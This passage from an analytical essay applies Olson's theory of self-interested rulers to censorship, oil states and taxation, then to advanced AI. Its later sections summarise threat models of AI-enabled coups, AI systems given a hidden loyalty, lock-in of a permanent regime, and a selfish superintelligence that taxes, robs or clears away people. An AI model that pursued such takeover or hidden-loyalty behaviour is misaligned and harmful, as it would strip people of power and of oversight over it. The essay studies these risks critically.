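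People who can discuss seeds can also discuss the government, and its opponents may learn how many of them there are. The ruler bears all the risk to his position but receives only part of the gain from open discussion.

Suppose national income is 100 and the ruler collects half. He has a discount factor of 0.97 and a 5% yearly risk of overthrow, so his position is worth 637. Free inquiry would raise national income to 110, but it would also raise his risk of overthrow to 6.5%. He would collect 55 a year and his position would be worth only 591, so he forbids it. If he received all of the extra income, he would collect 60 a year, his position would be worth 645, and he would allow it. If he receives only half of the extra income, he will allow free inquiry only if his risk of overthrow stays below about 5.8%.

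New knowledge also tends to raise tax revenue only after a long delay. This ruler values a unit of tax due in twenty years at about 0.2 today, while a perfectly secure ruler with the same patience values it at 0.54. Security therefore gives a ruler more reason to fund research. But even a secure ruler can often buy or copy what foreigners invent, which gives him much of the benefit of free inquiry without having to permit it.

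Peru provides some evidence of how dangerous rulers think an independent press is. In the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's security chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and kept records of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, 2004) found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a politician. In September 2000, a small cable channel he had not bribed showed a video of him bribing a congressman. Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months.

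### What frightened people tell a dictator

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described his "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear a dictator, the less he can learn about what they think of him, because his enemies praise him as much as his friends do.

Suppose 60% of people support a ruler, and 90% of the rest pretend to. If he asks everyone, 96% will say they support him. If his real support then falls to 30%, that figure drops only to 93%. If just half of his opponents were frightened enough to lie, the same loss of support would lower the figure from 80% to 65%, and he would notice. Wintrobe thought that uncertainty about their real support made dictators suspicious even of loyal people, and led them to spend heavily on buying support as well as on repression.

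A dictator also needs to know whether his officials are doing their jobs. He can ask the secret police, but they may share in what the officials steal. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that a dictator may tolerate journalists to get this information, and that he needs them less if he has oil. An oil field produces revenue even when the country's schools and tax offices are badly run.

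In the earlier example, free inquiry raised the ruler's income by 10%. If four-fifths of his income came from oil, the same improvement in the rest of the economy would raise his total income by only 2%. The highest risk of overthrow he would accept would then fall from about 5.8% to 5.2%.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tracked countries over time and found that a country's media were less free when it had more oil wealth, especially under a dictator. This fits their argument, but oil money also pays for censors and police, so a ruler who had always wanted to close the newspapers might have become able to afford it.

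A ruler can also allow the press partial freedom. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, modelled a government that lets journalists expose local officials but stops them before they reveal how widespread discontent is.

In a simplified version, a country has 1,000 districts, and each year 100, 200 or 400 of them are badly governed, with equal probability. People in those districts will revolt only if they are at least 75% sure that the number that year is 400. They know that their own district is more likely to be badly governed when more districts are, so they count their own misfortune as evidence of a higher number.

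| Press policy | In a year with 400 bad districts, how sure their people are that it is one | Do they revolt? | Share of bad districts exposed over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 100% | Yes | 100% |
| Stop after 150 reports | 67% | No | 57% |
| Stop after 100 reports | 57% | No | 43% |
| Report nothing | 57% | No | 0% |

If reporting stops at 150, people know it is not a good year, but they cannot tell whether there are 200 bad districts or 400. The ruler is safe, and a dishonest official still faces a considerable risk of exposure. If social tensions rise and people will revolt when they are only 60% sure, the ruler has to lower the limit to 100. He still has no reason to ban all reports, because a ban would make him no safer than the lower limit does.

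In 1994, China's state broadcaster began a prime-time programme called *Focus* that regularly investigated official corruption. The Communist Party supervised the broadcaster closely, so the programme looks more like a tool of the Party than an act of defiance by journalists.

The arrangement works only while journalists keep to local affairs, because free reporting on the whole country would let people work out how bad the year was. The arrangement also leaves the ruler badly informed when he most needs to know what is happening. In a year with 400 bad districts, he hears about 150 and does not know which the other 250 are. Lorentzen also showed that the internet may lead a government to give newspapers less freedom. One explanation is that people who already get bad news online need fewer newspaper reports to conclude that discontent is widespread.

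### What Chinese censors remove

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether censors were trying to stop criticism or collective organising. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors had read them, then checked later which had disappeared. When censors removed a post, they usually did so in less than a day.

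The team sorted the posts into 85 topics, found 87 sudden increases in discussion, and identified the event behind each. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd, concerned someone who had organised protests before, or stirred up the kind of nationalism that had led to protests.

For three such events, the censors removed about 80% of posts that took a side, whether they attacked the government or defended it. For three sensitive subjects without this potential, including the one-child policy and rising food prices, they removed about 10%, again regardless of side. They left up one blogger's post that called the one-child policy brutal and another's that accused a city's officials of greed and immorality. Yet they deleted a post that praised the government's efforts to compensate people and condemned a man who had carried out bombings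 over the demolition of housing.

Chinese censors also deleted posts about a rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had sent people rushing to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rumour had nothing to do with politics, but it had brought large numbers of people into the streets without the government's involvement.

These results fit the idea that a ruler wants to hear complaints but does not want the people who make them to meet. King and colleagues suggested that the Chinese leadership might use the surviving criticism to learn what people thought of its policies and officials, but they did not observe whether any leaders read it. They also could not count posts that people were too frightened to write, and acknowledged that these missing discussions were probably the ones the government cared about most.

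King, Pan and Roberts followed this with a randomised experiment in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, and again concluded that censors tolerated criticism unless it might lead to collective action. But Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) later pointed out, in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, that many of the posts in the 2013 study appeared while the government was asking the public to comment on proposed policies. Counting invited and uninvited criticism together could make censors look more tolerant than they were.

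Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, argued that the potential for collective action does not explain why censors delete some posts without it and leave up others that clearly have it. In his account, censors treat challenges to one-party rule differently from other complaints. That seems plausible, but the distinction cannot have been absolute in 2011, because one of the uncensored posts that King and colleagues quoted accused the Party of breaking a promise of democracy it had made more than sixty years earlier.

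The posts were also written before Xi Jinping became China's leader in late 2012. In 2013 China's highest court and chief prosecutors ruled that a person could go to prison for a false and defamatory post if others shared it 500 times. A census of deleted posts taken under that rule would miss more of what people wanted to say, because they would censor themselves more.

Censors are officials with interests of their own. In the 2011 data, they deleted criticism of censorship at a high rate throughout the six months, even when nobody was organising anything. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives to the media and found that the central authorities mainly restricted news that threatened stability, while provincial authorities also hid bad local news that could damage officials' careers. In Lorentzen's model, the central government wants journalists to report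 such local news.

A ruler who builds a censorship system to protect himself also gives his officials a way to keep information from him. In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness but had not criticised the government or called for a protest. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after investigators from Beijing had looked into the case, but by then Li had died of Covid-19.

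### What censorship did to scholars and their cities

Historical evidence shows more clearly that censorship harms research. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studies the Church's censorship of books by members of Italian universities and academies. Censorship keeps readers from existing ideas, but it can also lead scholars to choose safer subjects. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of the research, censorship reduced the average scholar's publications by 43%, and the move to safer subjects accounted for half of this reduction.

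At first, the scholars the Church censored were better than those it didn't. Both this gap and the amount of censorship shrank over time. The Church had less to ban once talented people had learned to avoid forbidden subjects, so a censor who bans few books may already have done most of his damage. The exact figure of 43% is uncertain because it comes from a model of how scholars choose their subjects, not from a direct comparison with an uncensored Italy.

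*The Long-Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2021) uses records of more than 67,000 trials by the Spanish Inquisition. Places where the Inquisition was more active are poorer today, and their people have less education and trust each other less. The association remains after accounting for earlier wealth and religiosity, which is evidence against the explanation that poor places attracted more inquisitors. Inquisitors also had a reason to prefer richer places, because they lived partly on fines and confiscated property.

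Most of the Inquisition's victims were not scholars, so we cannot tell how much of the damage came from lost inquiry and how much from neighbours learning to fear each other. Even if the whole effect is real, it gave the kings of Spain little reason to stop the persecution. A king with an annual discount factor of 0.97 who cared about every future heir would still value a loss of 100 at only about 0.2 if it fell two centuries later.

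Creative people were more common in cities that governed themselves. *Creativity over Time and Space* (Serafinelli and Tabellini, 2022) matched thousands of notable Europeans born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries with the history of their cities. After a city gained institutions that protected economic and political freedom, it produced and attracted more of these people. The city's population had not grown before this increase, which counts against the explanation that creative people simply gathered in booming towns.

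Self-government brought several freedoms at once, including safer property and more open trades, so this evidence is not specific to free speech. Lists of notable people are also biased towards those whom later generations admired. Still, all three studies suggest that people lose a good deal when rulers police ideas. They don't show that the rulers lost by it too, and Olson's argument extends to free inquiry only if they did.

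### Rival rulers as a refuge

Absolute rulers governed much of Europe in the seventeenth century, and many of them banned books, but European thinkers still made enormous progress. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that these thinkers owed much of their freedom to the rivalry between states. A ruler who drove out a scientist or a philosopher could lose him to a neighbouring ruler, who might want a famous man at court or want to annoy a rival.

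Thomas Hobbes fled from England to Paris in 1640 and returned about eleven years later, after his book *Leviathan* offended his fellow exiles and the French clergy. John Locke escaped to the Dutch Republic in 1683. Galileo spent his last years under house arrest near Florence, but a publisher in Leiden printed his final book in 1638. These men did not need a ruler who believed in free inquiry, because no single ruler controlled all the places where they could live or publish.

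In Ming China, by contrast, the philosopher Li Zhi had no rival Chinese court to flee to. The authorities arrested him in 1602 for his unorthodox writings, and he killed himself in prison.

Mokyr thought free inquiry required more than political division. Scholars also needed a shared language, a postal service and printers willing to smuggle books, so that people in one country could read about ideas banned in another. They had to be able to leave their country, too, which the Soviet Union later prevented most of its scientists from doing. Rivalry between states also caused frequent wars, and the victims might have preferred less political division even if it meant less free inquiry.

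Mokyr's explanation gives little reason to hope that a single secure ruler will protect thinkers. In his account, thinkers were protected because rulers limited one another. A ruler with no neighbours could ban a book without losing anyone to another country, and he would have no freer countries to copy discoveries from.

### When repression pays for research

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that political control and an advanced economy went together in the case of facial recognition in China. Many writers have expected rulers to face a choice between the two, since repression can drive away talented people and make the rest cautious. The study compared records of local unrest with government purchases of software that identifies faces in video. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, it used 9,267 instances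 of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

In the quarter after an outbreak of unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. Places that had bought more of the software later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the police they employed worked at desks.

Police bought the software where they expected trouble, so comparing places with and without it would not show whether it prevented protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which affect how likely protests are but have nothing to do with police budgets. When the weather made protests more likely, unrest rose less in places whose police had already bought a lot of the software. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, so richer or more modern local governments are probably not the explanation.

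The unrest data came from a database built largely from news reports. If better-equipped police also made it harder to report protests, the software would look more effective than it was. Even then, the cameras would have helped the government keep people from learning about each other's discontent, which appears to be Chinese censors' aim.

The firms benefited as well. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for shops and other private customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found that commercial software output rose more after these police contracts than after contracts with other government departments in the same places. They found no sign that firms without contracts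 lost out.

Government data help to explain this. Facial-recognition software improves when developers can train it on more images, and police cameras supply many. A firm that improves its software for the police can use what it learns in products for other customers, so more surveillance can speed up innovation in this industry.

Beraja and colleagues also suggested that a ruler who depends on these firms has a reason not to rob them. If so, the firms that build his cameras can trust his promise not to rob them more than a farmer can. They are safe as long as he needs their next product, but that need doesn't protect the people under surveillance.

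The study does not show that repression is good for innovation in general. The firms' new products were mostly small improvements, and Beraja and colleagues did not claim that China's success in AI came mainly from repression. We also cannot tell how much the same engineers would have invented in a freer country. But repression helped to pay for the technology in this industry, which is evidence that it does not always hold back a ruler's technology. Beraja and colleagues thought that aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemistry in imperial Germany might be earlier examples, since both governments appeared to gain power from the research they supported.

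Better surveillance may also remove a reason for tolerating critics. In the models of Egorov, Guriev, Sonin and Lorentzen, the ruler tolerates journalists because he has trouble watching his officials by other means. If software lets him detect a stolen payment or a false harvest report, he needs journalists less. Cameras at a protest, however, only show him who came, not that a policy is failing or why.

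### Engineers, statisticians and philosophers

A ruler can allow some kinds of inquiry and forbid others. An engineer who designs a better turbine raises output and tax revenue, and his work has no bearing on who should govern. A philosopher who questions the ruler's right to collect taxes brings in no revenue, and people she convinces may stop obeying the ruler.

Stalin's treatment of scientists partly fits this division. In August 1948 Soviet authorities banned genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who claimed he could change crops by changing their environment. Officials planned a meeting in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, but it never took place. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), linked the cancellation to the atomic bomb project, whose physicists needed both theories.

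Genetics doesn't fit the theory easily. Better crops would have brought the state more grain, so a ruler who wanted revenue should have protected geneticists as carefully as physicists. One difference is that a failed bomb test is obvious, whereas Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on the weather or on farmers who had ignored his instructions. By 1948 scientists who disagreed with him also had good reason to keep quiet, since Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had died in prison in 1943. Even useful science is therefore safe only if the ruler can tell that it is useful, and he may need free debate among scientists to find out.

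Social statistics are both useful and embarrassing to a ruler. Stalin's government needed to know the size of the population to plan the economy, but an accurate count would also show how many people were missing. The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, several million fewer than the government had led the public to expect. Stalin suppressed the results and had several of the statisticians arrested, and some of them shot. The officials who ran the next census knew this, so they had reason to fear reporting another low count.

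Rulers can also find it hard to keep scientists to their own subjects. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the government gave him the prestige that later made people listen to him. His concern about fallout from nuclear tests led him towards wider political questions, and in 1968 he published an essay abroad that called for intellectual freedom. The government removed him from secret work and in 1980 sent him into internal exile.

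A ruler who had nothing to fear from any of these people might let them all speak. Immanuel Kant suggested something like this in his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?* He thought that Frederick II of Prussia, who had a large and disciplined army, could say what a free state would not dare to: "Argue as much as you will, and about what you will, but obey!" On this view, security makes a ruler more tolerant.

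But such a ruler gains nothing from moral and political argument, so he has no financial reason to protect it if it offends him. When Frederick died in 1786, his nephew Frederick William II inherited the same army and taxpayers, but he tightened religious censorship in 1788. In 1794 his government reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion. Kant promised not to write or lecture on the subject again, and he kept quiet until the king died.

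## Rulers who do not need their subjects, from oil states to advanced AI

Frederick William II had a financial reason to protect the farmers and craftsmen who paid Prussia's taxes, but none to protect Kant. That reason weakens as people's work becomes less valuable to their ruler, and it could disappear if machines did the work better.

### What a less productive subject is worth

In the earlier worked example, people produced 20√G when nobody taxed them, where G was the ruler's spending on public goods. Replace the 20 with A, a measure of how productive people are. The ruler still sets a tax rate of one half, so he maximises

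(A/4)√G − G

He does best by spending A²/64 on public goods, which leaves him with another A²/64. His subjects keep A²/32.

| Productivity (A) | Public spending | Revenue left for the ruler | What subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

When productivity (A) falls to a tenth of its old level, subjects end up with a hundredth of what they had, partly because the ruler cuts spending on roads and police. If he still spent 6.25 after A fell to 2, his subjects would keep 1.25, but he would collect only 1.25 in tax. He therefore cuts spending until the last unit spent brings in one unit of tax.

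A can fall without people becoming lazier or less skilled. If machines make the same cloth for a tenth of the price, a weaver's output is worth a tenth as much.

People also take up land, water and energy that the ruler could use for something else. Suppose he could earn 1 unit a year from their land if they were gone. A purely selfish ruler would gain by removing them once A falls below 8. At that point they still produce 3 units a year more than the cost of their public goods, but he gets only 1 of those 3.

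Removing people also takes effort, and a secure ruler has more reason to make that effort. If A is 2, he gains about 0.94 a year by taking over the land. With a discount factor of 0.97 and no risk of overthrow, that gain is worth 31 to him today. If he has only an even chance of keeping power each year, it is worth less than 2. The long horizon that led the ruler to spare a productive farmer's estate also makes him more willing to remove a farmer when he would gain more by using the land himself.

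Landowners in the Scottish Highlands made a similar calculation in the early nineteenth century. The Countess of Sutherland's estate evicted thousands of tenants from inland valleys and let the land to sheep farmers, who could pay more rent. Her family had owned the land for centuries and expected to keep it. The estate offered many of the tenants small plots on the coast, where it hoped they would fish, so it still wanted to earn something from them. Unlike an absolute ruler, it also had to obey British law.

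### Whether oil makes rulers less accountable

In this model, outside income alone does not change the ruler's choices. A ruler with productive subjects who discovers oil worth 50 a year still gains from any road that brings in more tax than it costs. Oil has to affect his behaviour in some other way. He may have too few soldiers and officials to look after both the oil and his subjects, as when armed groups in Congo moved out of villages to tax coltan, or he may have more to lose.

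Suppose schools would add 1 a year to a ruler's income after costs, but educated subjects would raise his yearly risk of overthrow from 5% to 6%. If he collects 6.25 a year in taxes and has a discount factor of 0.97, his position is worth 80 without the schools and 82 with them, so he builds them. If he also receives 50 a year from oil, his position is worth 717 without the schools and 649 with them, so he doesn't.

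In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to show that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He thought oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many oil producers had been autocracies before anyone found oil there, so comparing them with other countries could mislead. Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they came to rely on natural resources.

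Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the years after about 1980, oil did seem to hinder democracy. This is a good answer, because the theory is about the ruler's income, not how much oil his country has. But it is a weaker claim than the original, mainly that oil helps existing autocrats survive.

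Oil can also help democracy. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argued that rich people in very unequal countries have less reason to fear elections when the government can spend oil money instead of taxing them. One of his main examples was Venezuela, which became a democracy in 1958.

Some of the best evidence on taxation and accountability comes from an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Jonathan Weigel reported in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The share of people who paid rose from almost nothing to about 12%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit evaluations of the government.

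Taxation made people in Kananga demand more from their rulers. A government with oil money can avoid such demands by not relying on taxes. Olson's mechanism is different, because in it the ruler looks after taxpayers even if they demand nothing.

### Generous and neglectful oil states

Rulers of oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Throughout that period, Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman and Teodoro Obiang ruled Equatorial Guinea.

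In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the oil money.

The two rulers had similar incomes and long reigns, so neither income nor length of rule can explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states when they faced a serious threat of revolt. Qaboos came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar backed by neighbouring South Yemen, so he had a reason to win people over that was unrelated to their taxes.

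Writers on AI sometimes overlook countries like Oman. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is hard to believe of Oman, given how far child deaths fell there.

Citizens are a minority in several of the Gulf monarchies. In Qatar, about nine people in ten are foreigners, and they do most of the work in private companies. Citizens receive free education and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. In 2021, Qatar introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, or about $275, plus allowances for food and housing. Until 2020, most foreign workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs.

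Gulf rulers often protect a citizen with little to do in a ministry better than a foreign builder who produces more. If the builder goes home or dies, another man will come for the same wage. Under Olson's argument, a ruler has a reason to keep a workforce, but little reason to care about any particular worker who is easy to replace. Citizens matter to the ruling family for other reasons, including kinship and the trouble they could cause.

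Even citizens are not entirely secure, because a ruler who is generous to them can save money by revoking some people's citizenship. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage.

### How earlier governments paid their way

Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, looked for a link between revenue and autocracy much further back in history. They studied 31 societies, including Athens, Rome, Angkor and the Maya city of Tikal, some at more than one date, for a total of 40 observations. Many of these societies left few written records, so the researchers scored them on 27 signs of how they made decisions, such as whether leaders met in a council house or a palace and whether monuments celebrated a single ruler.

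They also recorded how each government paid for itself. External income came from royal estates, slave labour, mines, war booty and control of long-distance trade. Internal income came from taxes on local people's work and harvests and from market fees. Governments with more sources of external income were more autocratic. External income accounted for 54% of the variation in autocracy, and population for only 11%. Internal income alone predicted autocracy less well, because every government in the sample had some.

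The researchers themselves scored the societies they knew best, and a correlation among 40 observations cannot show what caused what. A ruler who is already powerful can seize mines and estates, so autocracy may produce external income as well as result from it. Spectacular rituals centred on the ruler correlated slightly more strongly with autocracy than external income did, yet they are unlikely to have caused it.

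Slavery is the most awkward item on the list for Olson's theory. Feinman and colleagues counted it as external because rulers could control it without bargaining with taxpayers. But a ruler who lives on slave labour depends completely on other people's work. This gives him a reason to keep the slaves alive, but very little reason to treat them well if he can force them to work.

Feinman's essay for general readers, *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation*, described representation as a structural consequence of taxation. Some readers objected in the comments that Tokugawa Japan and imperial China had taxed their populations broadly and remained autocratic. They had a point. A government that needs many taxpayers may have to bargain with them, but it can also collect taxes by force.

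### When machines pay the taxes

Governments in most rich countries still depend largely on their citizens' work for revenue. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, and most of this comes from wages. In the United States, individual income taxes supplied about half of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes about a third and corporate taxes less than a tenth. Sales taxes also depend on wages, because most people buy things with their earnings.

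Drago and Laine expect this to change if AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Governments would then get most of their revenue from taxes on the companies that owned or used AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. By comparison, Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse. A government educates people partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If their skills no longer earned anything, the government would have no financial reason to pay for schools or support people between jobs. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and it has to prepare for the day when the oil runs out. A state with sufficiently capable AI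 might not need people for those jobs or have to prepare for losing its source of income.

Evidence from countries with outside income supports a less gloomy forecast for established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and it now saves much of the money in a national fund that was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly democratic ones did not. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from company profits, much of it from a few American firms, and still has free elections and good schools.

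But Norwegian and Irish governments need their citizens for more than tax. These governments can be voted out, and they rely on citizens to staff the army, the police and the courts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken all of these checks together. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government that abuses too many of their families risks their disobedience. Judges and officials have discretion in how they apply the law. If AI systems take over these jobs, people lose influence that they had even in countries where nobody votes.

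Their argument does not require a wicked ruler. A government that keeps people in charge of its army or its economy may fall behind a rival that relies on machines, so each has a reason to hand more control to machines. Public services might even improve for a while, and crime and petty corruption might fall. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people live comfortably but lose their influence. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Prices could rise until households could no longer pay, without anyone ordering an eviction as the ruler did when A fell below 8.

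*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But if mass unemployment led to riots or a financial crisis, companies could lose the money or the political permission to build more data centres. Governments would then need their citizens for longer, although a crisis can also bring an autocrat to power.

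*The benevolence of the butcher* imagines 10,000 people who own all the automated industry and can prosper whether or not anyone else does. McGuire and Olson's theory seems reassuring about such a group, because it would earn nearly all the country's market income. That would make it super-encompassing, so it would gain nothing by taxing others to enrich itself.

But the low tax rate in this result protects only what people earn for themselves, so it is little use to everyone outside the group if they earn close to nothing. The owners would still pay for public goods that made their own machines more productive, such as power lines, but they would have no such reason to pay for other people's schools. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats extreme economic concentration and the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome (a tail risk),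 and accepts that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he was ordered to drag lawmakers out and did not do it. Within hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

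*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if machines replaced the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. A leader could deploy military AI that obeyed only him. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that nobody detected in time. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup and develop weapons that nobody else could match.

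A ruler with such an army would not need to keep his promises to Myerson's captains. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition could shrink to a few technicians, or to nobody. AI-operated weapons would also reduce the threat of revolt, and that threat seems to have made Qaboos generous. Drago and Laine reject the hope that future autocrats would build welfare states as he did, partly because AI could spot rebels early and partly because a ruler who buys people off in a crisis can return to repression afterwards.

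Such a regime could also last much longer than earlier ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. Software does not age, and engineers or other AI systems could store many copies of it and compare them to find errors.

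The three did not claim that anyone would do this or that the result would necessarily be bad, since the same technology could preserve a free constitution. But it could also produce a ruler close to the perfectly secure one discussed earlier, who had no reason to fear his subjects' success and had reason to want it only because he still lived on their taxes.

### Whether a superintelligent autocrat would protect people

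Hardly anyone seems to have argued that a permanent ruler of this kind would treat people well out of self-interest. Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, comes closest in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He applied Olson's theory to an AI that is far more capable than any person and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy it from people or steal it.

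Thompson starts with people who can punish theft, for example by cutting the AI's electricity. If punishing the AI would hurt them less than tolerating the theft, their threat is believable, and the AI does better by paying. He then removes their defences one at a time. If they cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI becomes a stationary bandit, leaving them part of what they make so that it can take more next year.

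In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI pays in advance, an idea he borrowed from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor escape. He does not claim that the other outcomes are good, since people become worse off each time he removes a defence.

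His argument is a useful reply to the assumption that a powerful and selfish AI would automatically destroy people. But it holds only if what the AI can take from people is worth more to it than the land and energy they use. If the AI can mine zinc by itself using fewer resources, patience gives it no reason to spare them and may give it a reason to clear them away. Refusing to work is also a weak threat against a ruler who can use force. Leopold's soldiers, for example, took hostages to make villagers collect rubber.

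One possible reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 meals. The machine gives up 10 designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. Both can therefore gain if the person cooks and the machine designs.

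However, an hour of cooking saves the machine only 72 seconds. If the machine costs $10 an hour to run, its owner would pay the cook at most 20 cents for that hour. Comparative advantage means that a person is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Horses could still pull carts in 1960, but the United States had only about 3 million horses and mules by then, down from more than 25 million around 1915.

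People may remain valuable for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Many parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that parents without an income could not pay for one, and that the state would have no financial reason to do so for them. A ruler might also want human company or admiration, but a few thousand courtiers could provide that.

### Whether abundance would make generosity cheap

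*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the usual answers to the fear that AI will leave people without wages. Governments could pay everyone a basic income, or a superintelligence that shared human aims could make everything so plentiful that nobody needed a job. On this view, a ruler would need to care only a little about people to look after them, because doing so would cost him almost nothing.

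Enough economic growth would seem to make it easy to support everyone. Giving $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion a year, about 70% of what the world now produces. If output grew a thousandfold, the same payments would cost about 0.07% of output.

How much a slightly kind ruler would give depends on what else he wants. Let M be his total income, x what he spends on his own purposes and c what he gives to everyone else, and let w measure how much he cares about them. If each extra dollar matters less to him the more he already has, he might maximise

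ln x + w ln c

He then gives away a share w/(1 + w) of his income. If w is 0.001, this is about 0.1% of M, which in the richer world would be more than $14,000 a year for each person.

But suppose he wants as many machines or weapons as possible, and values the billionth as much as the first. He might then maximise

x + w ln c

In this case he gives away exactly w, however large M becomes. If w is $1 trillion, people get $125 a year each, whether the economy grows a hundredfold or a millionfold. A small amount of goodwill is enough if the ruler eventually runs out of uses for his money, but it may not be if he wants to conquer other planets or is in an arms race.

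In both cases, a ruler with no goodwill gives nothing. Existing autocracies do not always help their people, even when helping is cheap. Vaccines and mosquito nets cost a few dollars, and Equatorial Guinea had plenty of oil money, but more than a tenth of its babies were dying in 2010. Gulf monarchies pay foreign builders low wages, though they could easily afford higher ones. Some rulers also want to harm particular groups, and greater wealth makes that easier to afford too.

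The argument from abundance therefore depends on the ruler's goodwill. Many powerful people have some, and most would probably rather not let others starve when they could prevent it by giving up almost nothing. But this means trusting the ruler's character, whereas Olson's theory was meant to work even for a ruler who cared about nobody.

### Ownership and law

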